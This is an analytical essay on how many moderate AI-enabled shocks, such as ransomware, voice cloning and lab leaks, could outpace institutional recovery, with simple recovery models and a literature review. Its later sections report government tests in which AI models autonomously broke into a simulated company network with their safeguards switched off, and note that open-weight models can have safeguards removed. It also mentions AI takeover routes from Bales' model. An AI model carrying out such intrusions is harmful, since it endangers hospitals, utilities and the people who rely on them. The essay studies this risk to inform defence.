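# Compounding moderate shocks: how AI-enabled cyberattacks, disinformation and outbreaks could wear down institutions

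## The claim and the terms it needs

Most writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about single events, such as a system that escapes human control or an engineered plague. A smaller literature covers a slower route to catastrophe, in which AI helps cause many moderate disasters and institutions fall behind in repairing the damage.

Suppose a country the size of Britain has the following year. In February, criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital group and lock its records, and surgeons cancel most planned operations for five weeks. In May, during a wildfire, someone clones the regional fire chief's voice and sends thousands of people a false order to evacuate along a road that the fire then crosses. In August, an infection that escaped from a small laboratory fills the wards of the same hospitals, which are still working through the operations cancelled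 in February. In November, an outage stops card payments for four days. The country survives all four events, and if only one had happened, life would probably have returned to normal within a year.

The claim is that a long enough run of such years could damage institutions faster than they recover, until one or more societies permanently lose the ability to do essential things. AI matters here mainly because it could cause more shocks. It can speed up attacks and let less skilled people carry them out. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) makes this point about cyberattacks. The claim could be true without anyone building a superintelligence or intending the overall result.

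### How big is a moderate shock?

A moderate shock is an event that disrupts essential services or causes serious loss for days to months, but that existing institutions can survive and repair. The British risk register helps to put numbers on this by scoring the impact of the worst plausible version of each of 95 risks, from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). A score of 3 is labelled "moderate" and means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. A cyberattack on a water company that takes several months to fix gets this score. In an earlier edition of the register, the catastrophic level was more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*.

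For a country like Britain, a moderate shock lasts from a few days to some months, kills up to about a thousand people, and costs very roughly between £100 million and £10 billion. This range is wider than the official "moderate" because the official scale has another level between moderate and catastrophic. The WannaCry ransomware attack on the National Health Service is a borderline case by cost, at £92 million. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses that figure to illustrate what such attacks can do.

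COVID-19 far exceeds these bounds. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, links it to more than 200,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, about 200 times the upper limit. Anyone who uses the pandemic as evidence about moderate outbreaks has to allow for this difference in scale.

The British government also separates acute risks, such as a fire or a flood, from chronic ones, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. It lists the evolving impact of AI among the chronic risks. According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, published with the 2023 register, chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. Moderate shocks are acute, but if the claim is right, they might leave chronic harm behind.

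### Dysfunction, collapse and extinction

Civilisational dysfunction means a lasting inability, across many societies at once, to provide basic services, keep order and coordinate decisions. People are alive and governments still hold office, but the water supply is unreliable, the courts run years behind, and nobody can organise a vaccination campaign across borders. In a collapse, the institutions themselves break up and the survivors have to try to build new ones, while extinction means that no humans survive.

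The term "existential risk" blurs these outcomes because it covers both extinction and any permanent decline in humanity's prospects. Dysfunction could therefore count as existential if it never ended, but not if it ended after thirty years, however severe it was. According to the forum summary *civilizational vulnerabilities*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, which would be more than a billion people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. A world could be badly dysfunctional and stay well short of both thresholds.

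### How one disaster relates to another

The February attack and the August outbreak in the invented year are unrelated, except that the outbreak arrives before the hospitals have dealt with the attack. Disaster researchers call such events consecutive disasters. *Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters* (de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues, 2020) defines them as two or more disasters that occur in succession and whose direct impacts overlap in space before recovery from the earlier one is complete. One of its cases is Haiti, which was still recovering from tropical cyclones eighteen months earlier when the 2010 earthquake, which the storms had not caused, struck. The earthquake left 1.5 million people homeless and contributed to the return of cholera after more than a century.

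Whether disasters count as consecutive depends on who is recovering. About 20 cyclones hit the Philippines each year, so the national government may face the next one while still paying for the last, although a given village is likely to suffer from only one in a season. The same will hold for cyberattacks, where a national response team can be permanently overloaded even though each of its clients has had only one bad month.

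Other relations between failures need other remedies:

- In a compound event several drivers or hazards combine, and none of them need be extreme. Rainfall in California in 2014 was low without being a record low, and unusual heat turned the shortage into an extreme drought.
- In a cascade the failure of one system causes the failure of others. The Tohoku earthquake of 2011 and the tsunami that followed led to the meltdown at the Fukushima nuclear plant.
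- In a common-cause failure several systems go down together because they share a weakness, a supplier or an attacker, and none of them brought down another. The global IT outage of July 2024 began with one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals alike.

A backup generator protects a hospital against a cascade that starts in the power grid, but not against a bug in software that every hospital uses. Cascades are hardest to stop where there is interdependence, meaning two systems each need the other's output to work. For example, a power grid needs telecommunications to coordinate its power stations, and the telecommunications need electricity from the grid. In practice the categories overlap, and de Ruiter and colleagues use "consecutive" broadly enough to include compound events and cascades.

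### Function, buffers and resilience

Function is how much of its normal work an institution or service is doing, from 0 to 100 per cent. The deficit is the share it is not doing. If a hospital group normally performs 1,000 operations a week and manages 400 after an attack, its function is 40 per cent and its deficit is 60 per cent. Recovery time is how long function takes to return to a stated level. The choice of level matters because the group might reach 90 per cent in five weeks but need a year for the rest. A buffer is anything that absorbs a shock before function falls. Buffers include spare money, staff, stock and capacity, as well as goodwill, such as the readiness of nurses to work double shifts in an emergency.

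Resilience means resisting, recovering and adapting. An institution resists when its buffers keep function from falling much, recovers when function comes back, and adapts when it changes so that the next shock of the same kind does less harm. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) makes similar distinctions for whole societies. Coping capacity covers absorbing and recovering from an event in the short term, adaptive capacity covers planning and adjustment over a longer term, and transformative capacity covers changes to the institutions themselves. An institution can have some of these abilities without the others. A hospital that spends everything it has on restoring its old computer system recovers quickly but does not adapt. Adaptation is also one of the main reasons to doubt the whole claim, since people learn from shocks, and a society that has had ten may handle the eleventh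 better than the first.

But a system can fail to recover from damage in two ways. The first is by crossing a threshold, the level of deficit beyond which it declines further instead of recovering. A hospital ward has crossed one when it is so short of nurses that the remaining ones resign. The second is hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes more than removing its cause. Engineers can restore a hospital's computers in a month, but the nurses who left during that month may have found other work.

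### The accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the fullest statement of the claim in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that AI can cause an existential catastrophe through many "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that, over the years, weaken the resilience of the whole system until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

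Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, which concerns abrupt, large-scale events. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes over the world's resources to do so. In that case the damage comes from a single source that can reach nearly every system people depend on, and nothing restrains it once it has started. On the accumulative path, many different AI systems each cause local disruptions. These spread only along certain connections, from one cluster of institutions to the next, and disruptions from different sources make each other worse where they meet. As disruptions accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new one is more likely to add to the existing instability than to fade away. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which are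 individually minor but together change the climate.

An illustrative scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER" is set in 2040. MISTER stands for Manipulation, Insecurity threats, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation, and Rights infringement. By then, AI assistants and agents run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart devices. They also combine the devices into botnets, networks of hijacked machines, which launch increasingly sophisticated attacks on power grids and communications. Private laboratories with minimal expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

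Meanwhile, democracies have come to watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one. Universal basic income comes up as a remedy, but it falls short because of political constraints and companies' resistance to the taxes that would pay for it.

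Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have built up distrust, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems that used to make small errors now make serious ones under the new conditions, and the failures reach healthcare and communications. Governments with emergencies at home cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh describes the result as a state of global dysfunction in which irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

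The trigger makes this story hard to use as support for the claim about moderate shocks. The UK government gives a national power outage, in Britain alone, its top score for impact. Simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents are much larger, and might wreck even a world that had just had a quiet decade. In Kasirzadeh's general argument, "a modest perturbation" should be enough once systems are fragile enough. The scenario doesn't show how much of the ruin comes from the years of weakening and how much from the size of the final attack. To separate the two, we would have to imagine the same attack on an undamaged world, or a much smaller attack on the damaged one.

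Much of the build-up also consists of ongoing conditions, but the narrower claim is about shocks. Unemployment, surveillance and concentrated wealth are chronic risks in the British sense. They may well reduce a society's ability to absorb shocks, but they could do so without any hospital attack or false evacuation order, and we can learn little from them about whether repeated shocks do lasting harm.

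A third difficulty is the near absence of anyone who fights back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the political conflict and collective action that such harms would provoke. As a criticism of the hypothesis this goes a little too far. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, to allow for local recoveries, and a capacity for self-correction has to exist before it can shrink. As a criticism of the 2040 story it seems right to me­asure the gap by the basic income, which is the only substantial response in it and which fails. Kasirzadeh does not show why repair should lose the race against damage, and the claim depends on that race. (Kasirzadeh does reply to two other objections, that past civilisational collapses were not final and that the model is too complex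 to be useful.)

### Earlier and neighbouring versions

The idea is older than the recent interest in AI. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complained that research on existential risk looked too much at spectacular hazards, and borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of harm, vulnerability is a weakness inside human systems, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard, and it becomes a risk when buildings that cannot withstand the shaking are in an earthquake zone. Because the three terms multiply, a small hazard can pose a large risk if the system it strikes is weak enough. Liu and colleagues' AI examples include automated cyberattacks, computational propaganda and unemployment. None of these is catastrophic alone, but together they might damage international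 cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with other dangers.

The formula is a way of sorting risks, and nobody has measured its terms for a civilisation. It also leaves out time and takes vulnerability as given, so it cannot be used to work out whether a fourth shock does more harm than the first. Kasirzadeh adds this missing step by hypothesising that each disruption raises vulnerability to the next.

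Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, splits a closely related "polycrisis" model into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and the total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. One proposed interaction is that the harms exhaust society's capacity. Responding to attacks takes money, staff and attention away from everything else, and frequent disasters may cause "disaster fatigue", in which defeatism and failing institutions keep a society from using even the resources it has. The main example is Britain's health system, which had little spare capacity at the peaks of COVID-19, a shock far above the moderate range.

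Bales aims to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves aside how AI might help defenders. The model also ends differently from Kasirzadeh's. Bales develops three routes to catastrophe, each easier in a weakened society: extreme concentration of power, a slide into AI control of society, and an outright AI takeover. So the paper supports the idea that harms use up the capacity to respond, but gives much less support to the idea that exhausted institutions would themselves add up to lasting worldwide dysfunction.

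Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses financial crises as a real case of accumulating risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as a bank that ran short could borrow from another, the system withstood shocks, and no failure prompted stricter rules. Then reserves passed a tipping point. The case shows that a system can lose most of its buffers with no visible deficit. But the banks ran down their reserves in good times, without a series of shocks forcing them to. The case is therefore decent evidence that thresholds exist, but weak evidence that repeated shocks push institutions past them.

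*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which economies and states keep working, and may even thrive by the usual measures, while people lose influence over them because these systems no longer need human labour and thought. In the claim about compounding shocks, the systems stop working, and people go without hospitals or payments regardless of who is in charge. The two are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, defines "gradual loss of control" in nearly Kasirzadeh's words but then illustrates it with AI taking people's jobs.

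### The claim as six premises

The claim has six premises, and all of them must hold for its conclusion about the whole world to follow. If, for illustration, each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be about 12 per cent. The first five could also hold in only one country, which would be a national disaster but far short of civilisational dysfunction.

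1. AI makes moderate shocks so frequent that new ones often arrive before recovery from earlier ones is complete.
2. The shocks spread beyond the system they first hit, to other services and other institutions.
3. Responding to them drains the buffers of institutions faster than the institutions can refill them.
4. As buffers shrink, recovery slows, so that a shock of the same size leaves a longer deficit than it would have done before.
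5. Some of the damage lasts even when the shocks stop, because systems have crossed a threshold or because of hysteresis.
6. Lasting damage builds up in many societies at once, and too few healthy ones remain to help the others recover.

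## How repeated shocks add up when recovery is slow

Premises 4 and 5 are that repeated shocks slow recovery and that some of the damage outlasts the shocks. Two small models show what would have to be true for that to happen. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any society, because nobody has measured the quantities involved.

In the invented year, each shock takes away 10 percentage points of the hospital group's normal function, and people repair the damage between shocks. The models differ only in how well repair works once the damage is severe.

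### If recovery never weakens

In the simpler model, staff repair the same share of the remaining deficit every month, however large it is. Writing D for the deficit and r for the recovery rate,

dD/dt = −rD

If it takes a year to repair half of any deficit, r is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. Now let a shock of size d arrive every T years. Between shocks the deficit shrinks to a fraction e^(−rT) of what it was, and the next shock adds d. The peaks rise at first and then level off, because a larger deficit also means more repair per year. Once they have levelled off, each peak equals what remains of the previous one plus d, which gives

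peak = d / (1 − e^(−rT))

If a shock comes every two years, three quarters of the damage at each peak heals before the next shock, and the peak levels off at 13 points. If a shock comes every six months, only 29 per cent heals before the next one, and the peak levels off at 34 points.

The average deficit follows from the cost of a single shock. Vogel and Langendörfer (2026), in *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS*, a paper on networks of computer-controlled machinery, show that the total impact of a disturbance over time is its peak divided by the recovery rate. For the hospital group that is 10/0.69, or about 14 point-years, the same as losing 14 per cent of one year's work. One such cost every T years gives

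mean = d / (rT)

The average loss is 7 points when shocks come every two years and 29 points when they come every six months, so it rises only roughly in proportion to the number of shocks.

When the shocks stop, a deficit of 34 points falls to 17 within a year and to about 1 after five years. The deficit shrinks at the same rate however frequent the shocks were, so frequency alone never makes the damage permanent. If the attacks kept coming, it would matter little to patients that the damage wasn't permanent. But stopping the attacks would be enough for the institution to recover, and nobody would have to rebuild it.

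### If recovery weakens as the damage deepens

Vogel and Langendörfer justify the constant rate only as an approximation for small deviations from normal. A hospital that has lost a tenth of its function still has technicians, managers and cash to put things right. One that has lost half may be short of all three. The second model allows for this:

dD/dt = −rD(1 − D/C)

Here C is the threshold, set at 50 points. A very small deficit heals at the old rate. At 25 points it heals at half that rate, at 50 it stops healing, and above 50 it grows even without another shock.

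To stay below the threshold for good, the hospital must be able to heal a full 10 points between one shock and the next. Near zero there is little to repair, and near 50 repair is feeble, so the quickest 10 points lie exactly in the middle, from 30 down to 20. The ratio D/(C − D) makes the time easy to work out, since under this equation it shrinks at the constant rate r. Between 30 and 20 points it falls from 30/20 to 20/30, a factor of 2.25, and ln(2.25)/0.69 is about 1.17 years. In general the quickest stretch runs from (C + d)/2 to (C − d)/2, so

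critical interval = (2/r) × ln((C + d) / (C − d))

If shocks come closer together than this, repair can't keep up at any depth, and the deficit must eventually cross the threshold.

| Gap between 10-point shocks | Constant recovery | Recovery that weakens with depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | peak settles at 13 points | peak settles at 15 points |
| 1.2 years | peak settles at 18 points | peak settles at 26 points |
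| 1 year | peak settles at 20 points | crosses 50 at the 17th shock |
| 6 months | peak settles at 34 points | crosses 50 at the 8th shock |

With yearly shocks, the first five peaks are 10, 16, 19, 22 and 24 points. Over the next eight years the peak rises by less than two points a year, to 37 at the thirteenth shock. It then rises faster, reaching 46 at the sixteenth and 53 at the seventeenth. All the shocks are the same size, a fifth of the distance from normal function to the threshold.

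An inspector who visited in the ninth or tenth year might well have concluded that the hospital had stabilised. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes such "long transients", in which a system seems to have settled and then shifts suddenly although nothing outside it has changed. One cause is a "ghost", the lingering influence of a steady state that no longer exists. If shocks come every 1.15 years, just below the critical interval, the hospital crosses the threshold at the fifty-sixth shock, after 63 years.

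The hospital's recovery visibly slows as the shocks accumulate. It would need 1.2 years to halve its deficit after the first yearly shock, and almost four after the sixteenth. Ecologists use the term critical slowing down when a system takes longer to recover from disturbances as it approaches a threshold. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, gives the example of a small lake that recovers more slowly from each drought than from the last, until a new disturbance arrives before it has recovered. Slow recovery is therefore a sign of the danger as well as part of its cause. It is not a reliable sign, however, because a large enough outside shock can push a system past its threshold with no warning, as *Early warning signals* (2013) points out.

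Crossing the threshold need not be final either. After the seventeenth shock, if no more follow, the deficit takes about three years to grow from 53 points to 100. Immediate outside help worth a little over 3 points would bring the deficit back below the threshold, and the hospital would recover. A year later it would need 7 points of help, and two years later 16. Hastings and colleagues similarly note that quick action may save coral reefs even after they have passed a tipping point. The claim needs premise 6 because whether a threshold is a point of no return depends partly on whether anyone nearby can still help.

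### The flow-kick framework

The critical interval is a special case of a more general result from ecology. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) treats a disturbed system as alternating between "flows", when it develops undisturbed, and "kicks", which change its state instantly. Any regular pattern of disturbance can be plotted as a point on a chart, with the time between kicks on one axis and their size on the other. A curve called the resilience boundary separates the patterns that a system can withstand from those that drive it over its threshold. For an equation of the same form as the hospital's, the paper derives the boundary d = C × tanh(rT/4), which is the formula for the critical interval solved for d.

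Their main example is an imaginary fishery. Left alone, the stock grows to 100 kilotonnes, but it dies out if it ever falls below 20. A fleet can catch an average of 48 kilotonnes a year indefinitely by taking 12 every three months, with the stock moving between about 73 and 85. Catching the same yearly average by taking 40 kilotonnes every ten months destroys the fishery.

The hospital behaves the same way. It can survive 10-point shocks every 15 months but not 30-point shocks every 45 months, though both average 8 points a year. In these models, many moderate shocks are safer than a few large ones that do the same total damage, which counts against one version of the claim about moderate shocks. Moderate shocks are the greater danger only if they are frequent enough to do more total damage, so premise 1 has to involve a real increase in damage, not just the same damage split into smaller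 shocks.

The boundary also explains why the distance to a threshold overstates resilience when shocks repeat. That distance correctly measures how large a single shock a healthy system can survive. The undisturbed fishery can lose almost 80 kilotonnes and recover. But if the fleet is taking 12 kilotonnes every three months, an extra loss of 35 is enough to destroy the stock, because the harvests continue during the recovery. Likewise, a hospital hit every 1.2 years peaks at 26 points, 24 below the threshold of 50, but after one extra shock of 8 points at the peak, the regular shocks would keep pushing the level up until it crossed the threshold.

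At the other extreme, when shocks are so small and frequent that they act as a steady drain, only the average loss per year matters. The hospital can repair at most rC/4, or about 8.7 points a year, so any faster drain will eventually take it past the threshold.

Measuring how fast an institution recovers from minor trouble doesn't show what size and frequency of shocks it can survive. Meyer and colleagues compare two fish stocks that have the same threshold and the same recovery rate after small losses, but regrow at different speeds when badly depleted. *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, a review of resilience measures by Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), uses the same pair to show that one stock survives a harvest of 24 kilotonnes every six months while the other does not. Similarly, a hospital's record of fixing brief computer failures may not show how it would cope at half strength.

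*Longer* gaps between shocks can sometimes cause a collapse in a model with two variables, although more time to recover always helps in a model with one. Meyer and colleagues add equal pulses of fresh meltwater to a classic model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, which tracks temperature and salinity. With 0.1 units of time between pulses, the existing circulation survives, but with a full unit it reverses. After a pulse, the system swings further from its resting state before returning, and another pulse that arrives during the swing reverses the circulation.

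Something similar is conceivable in a hospital. After an attack, the backlog of operations might shrink for months while the staff clearing it become exhausted. A second attack could then do more harm in the fourth month than in the first week. The boundary is also less exact when there are several variables. Krakovská and colleagues call it a precautionary threshold in that case, because a system that crosses it may still recover on its own.

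### Shocks that arrive at random

Shocks come at irregular intervals. The simplest assumption is a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently at a constant average rate. Such arrivals cluster more than most people expect. Suppose there is an average of one shock a year, and the recovery time, defined here as the time to repair half the damage, is also one year. The chance of three or more shocks within one recovery time is then 8 per cent. That chance falls to 1.4 per cent if shocks are half as frequent and rises to 32 per cent if they are twice as frequent, so the danger of a cluster can grow much faster than the number of shocks. At an average of one shock a year, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one calendar year in a decade will bring three or more.

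A cluster of shocks can tip a system even when each shock is too small to do so alone. According to Hastings and colleagues, this can happen only if the gaps between shocks are shorter than the time the system takes to settle again.

Under constant recovery, bunching leaves the average deficit unchanged, at 14 points for one shock a year, but makes the extremes worse. *Exact mean first-passage time and a Poisson-smoothing crossover in renewal shot noise* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average time until a deficit first passes a chosen level. The formula assumes that shocks also vary in size, with many small ones and a few large. If shocks average 10 points and arrive on average once a year, the mean wait before the deficit first exceeds 50 points is 27.5 years. The mean wait for a single shock of more than 50 points would be 148 years, so most of the danger in this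 example comes from accumulation. Doubling the frequency of shocks cuts the 27.5-year wait to about 7 years.

With constant recovery, even a deficit above 50 would close. If 50 is a true threshold, though, no average gap between randomly timed shocks is entirely safe, and the hospital can at best go a long time before crossing it. Meyer and colleagues prove that a system with one variable is safe from irregular shocks as long as their size and spacing stay within limits on the safe side of the boundary. Shocks that follow a Poisson process have no minimum gap, so they eventually break those limits.

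It is doubtful that AI-enabled shocks are independent. An attacker can wait until a hospital is busy with something else, and if a model finds a flaw in widely used software, several gangs may exploit it in the same fortnight. Both would make shocks cluster more than they do in a Poisson process. But dependence can also spread shocks out. In *Multi-hazard dependencies can increase or decrease risk*, Hillier, Matthews and colleagues (2020) found in rail network data that some hazards tend not to occur in the same season, so an analysis that ignores this overestimates the worst case. Similarly, criminals might see little point in extorting a hospital whose systems another gang has already locked.

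### Losses that add and losses that interact

People often say that the total risk from several related dangers must be greater than the sum of its parts. For expected loss, meaning the average loss weighted by probability, that isn't true just because the dangers are correlated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI failures might combine, set out the rule:

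expected total loss = sum of the expected losses

Expected losses add up whether or not the shocks are independent. Suppose a cyberattack and an outbreak each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and each would cost £1 billion. The expected total is £200 million a year. Both happen in 1 per cent of years if they are independent and in 10 per cent if they always come together. A £2 billion loss is therefore ten times as likely when they come together, but the expected total is the same.

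That changes if one event makes the other more expensive. If the outbreak costs £3 billion when it strikes hospitals that an attack has already crippled, the expected total for independent events rises only to £220 million, because they rarely coincide. If they always coincide, it rises to £400 million. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist on estimating each loss within the interacting system, since a figure taken from an isolated scenario may be wrong.

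In the hospital model with constant recovery, the deficit is always the sum of the deficits each shock would have left on its own, so two 20-point shocks cause a total loss of 58 point-years whether they arrive together or decades apart. In the model with weakening recovery, the total is 74 point-years if the shocks are far apart and 116 if they arrive together, because each slows recovery from the other.

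Interactions between shocks can also reduce the total damage, since an attacker can't switch off a computer that is already off. This makes it hard to infer the effect of interactions from raw loss figures. According to PreventionWeb, the United Nations' website on disaster risk, a 2026 study found that European floods combined with other hazards, such as windstorms or heatwaves, cost on average 2.8 times as much as floods alone. Interaction may explain some of the difference, but the combined losses also include damage from the other hazard, and the floods in those events may have been larger to begin with.

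### The assumption that carries the claim

The claim depends on recovery weakening a great deal as damage deepens. If recovery doesn't weaken, more frequent shocks cause a deeper deficit, but it lasts only as long as the shocks do. Suppose a repair crew can fix at most 8 points of damage a year, however much is broken. Under yearly 10-point shocks, the backlog grows by 2 points a year and brings the hospital to a standstill at the forty-sixth shock. Once the shocks end, though, the crew clears the whole backlog in twelve and a half years. This limit on repairs is enough for premise 4 but not for premise 5, which requires that either recovery turns into further decline beyond some depth, as in the second model, or some damage never heals at any depth because of hysteresis.

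Even if recovery does go into reverse, the crossing at the seventeenth shock is easy to avoid. Any of three small changes to the yearly case would prevent it:

- Each shock removes 8.5 points and not 10.
- Each shock removes a tenth of the function that is left, and not a tenth of normal function. The peak then settles at 25 points.
- People learn enough from each shock to make the next one 1 per cent smaller. The peak then reaches 29 points around the sixteenth shock and declines from there.

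Equally large improvements by the attackers would make the crossing happen sooner. We therefore can't use the second model to predict whether a real institution near its boundary would cross it, and small differences in how much either side learns might decide the outcome.

It is reasonable to expect recovery to weaken as damage deepens, because damage usually comes from outside the system, while repair depends on parts of the system that the damage may have reached. *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (2020) reports that flooded roads slowed the repair of power cuts, and that some roads mattered far more than others. Di Muro and La Rocca (2015), in *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, model two or more networks that depend on each other, where crews can repair only the failed parts that border the largest working section. In their model, the whole system recovers if the probability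 of repair is above a critical value and abruptly collapses if it is below.

A shortage of money can have the same effect as broken roads. *The Epidemic-Driven Collapse in a System with Limited Economic Resource* (2020) models an economy that has to pay for its response to an epidemic. Beyond a critical point, the economy can't return to a stable state. It may hold out for a long time before it collapses in steps. Borrowing makes the collapse less severe, so debt is a buffer in the sense used here.

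Hallegatte (2005), in *A dynamical approach to the macroeconomic consequences of extreme events*, used an economic model to calculate that, for whole countries, knock-on effects can multiply the direct costs of extreme events by 20. The model also contains a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in conditions produces a different kind of outcome. Hallegatte and Hourcade (2006), in *Why economic growth dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, suggest that this bifurcation may partly explain why some poor countries that suffer repeated natural disasters fail to develop. That would be a real case of the pattern the claim describes, but they offer it only as a possible, partial explanation, and poor countries have many other reasons for staying poor.

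The opposite assumption, that deeper damage attracts more help, is also reasonable. *Resource Redistribution Method for Short-Term Recovery of Society after Large Scale Disasters* (2014) models cities that share resources, and in its model greater damage brings more cities into the recovery. Similarly, governments send troops and money to a flooded region but not to a flooded street. We need evidence from agencies that have faced one disaster after another to find out which pattern is more common. For AI-enabled shocks, a lot depends on whether the helpers have been hit too. Neighbouring hospitals can take in patients after a fire at one of them, but not after a cyberattack that has also locked their own records.

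## Cyberattacks and outages as frequent shocks

Cyberattacks are a good test of premise 1, that AI makes shocks frequent enough to interrupt recovery, because criminals and governments already use AI in them and an attack that works once is easy to repeat. In the two models, the damage depended on how often shocks came, how large they were and how many arrived together. AI won't necessarily change all of these in the same direction. For instance, if attacks become easier, there will probably be more of them, but many of the extra ones may be too small to count as moderate shocks.

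### What AI models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak route planted for the models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. It may still fail sometimes, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would get through twelve runs in a row about once in twenty tries.

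For premise 1, the cost of a run matters more than the success rate. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported medians of $168 and 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a gang could make a thousand attempts for $168,000, roughly the yearly salary of one senior security specialist.

A real gang would probably do worse than the models did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, so a clumsy attacker ran little risk. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The models only had to gain administrator control of one part of the network, whereas causing a moderate shock would require stopping a service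 for days. But better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved the results, and Thesis9 reports that AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier 32-step network, though AISI recorded success in only 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete, measured by how long human experts need for them. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Models still fail against some targets, however. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and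 hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the next, harder class.

Safeguards on the leading models help only until people can download similar models and remove the safeguards. In 2025, these open-weight models trailed the leaders in cyber skill by six to ten months, and AISI later found a narrower gap. Even with a lag of six to ten months, open-weight models could match the Zero Energy result between about May and September 2027. AISI warns, though, that its comparison may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the leaders' most recent jumps.

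Attacking power and water systems also requires an understanding of industrial equipment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. In 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Three others that Frenos placed at the frontier succeeded only 18 to 32 per cent of the time, and the best foreign open-weight model 36 per cent. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell why the results differed so much. It also tested only planning, and it sells security to the operators it is warning.

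Sabin adds that unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial systems, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. If so, the number of shocks depends partly on how many people attempt attacks. Cheap AI would then lead to more shocks by encouraging more people to try, even if most of them were incompetent.

### What attackers have done so far

National response teams already deal with overlapping incidents. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC handled 204 incidents it classed as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. It ranked 18 as highly significant, and that group probably includes most of the moderate shocks. If each of the 18 took six weeks to deal with and they arrived at random, the team would have two in progress on average, and none for only about an eighth of the year.

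The evidence that AI has since raised the number of attacks is recent and imprecise. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. By late September software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Then on 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Some of this rise may come from gangs switching from manual methods to AI, which increases the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total.

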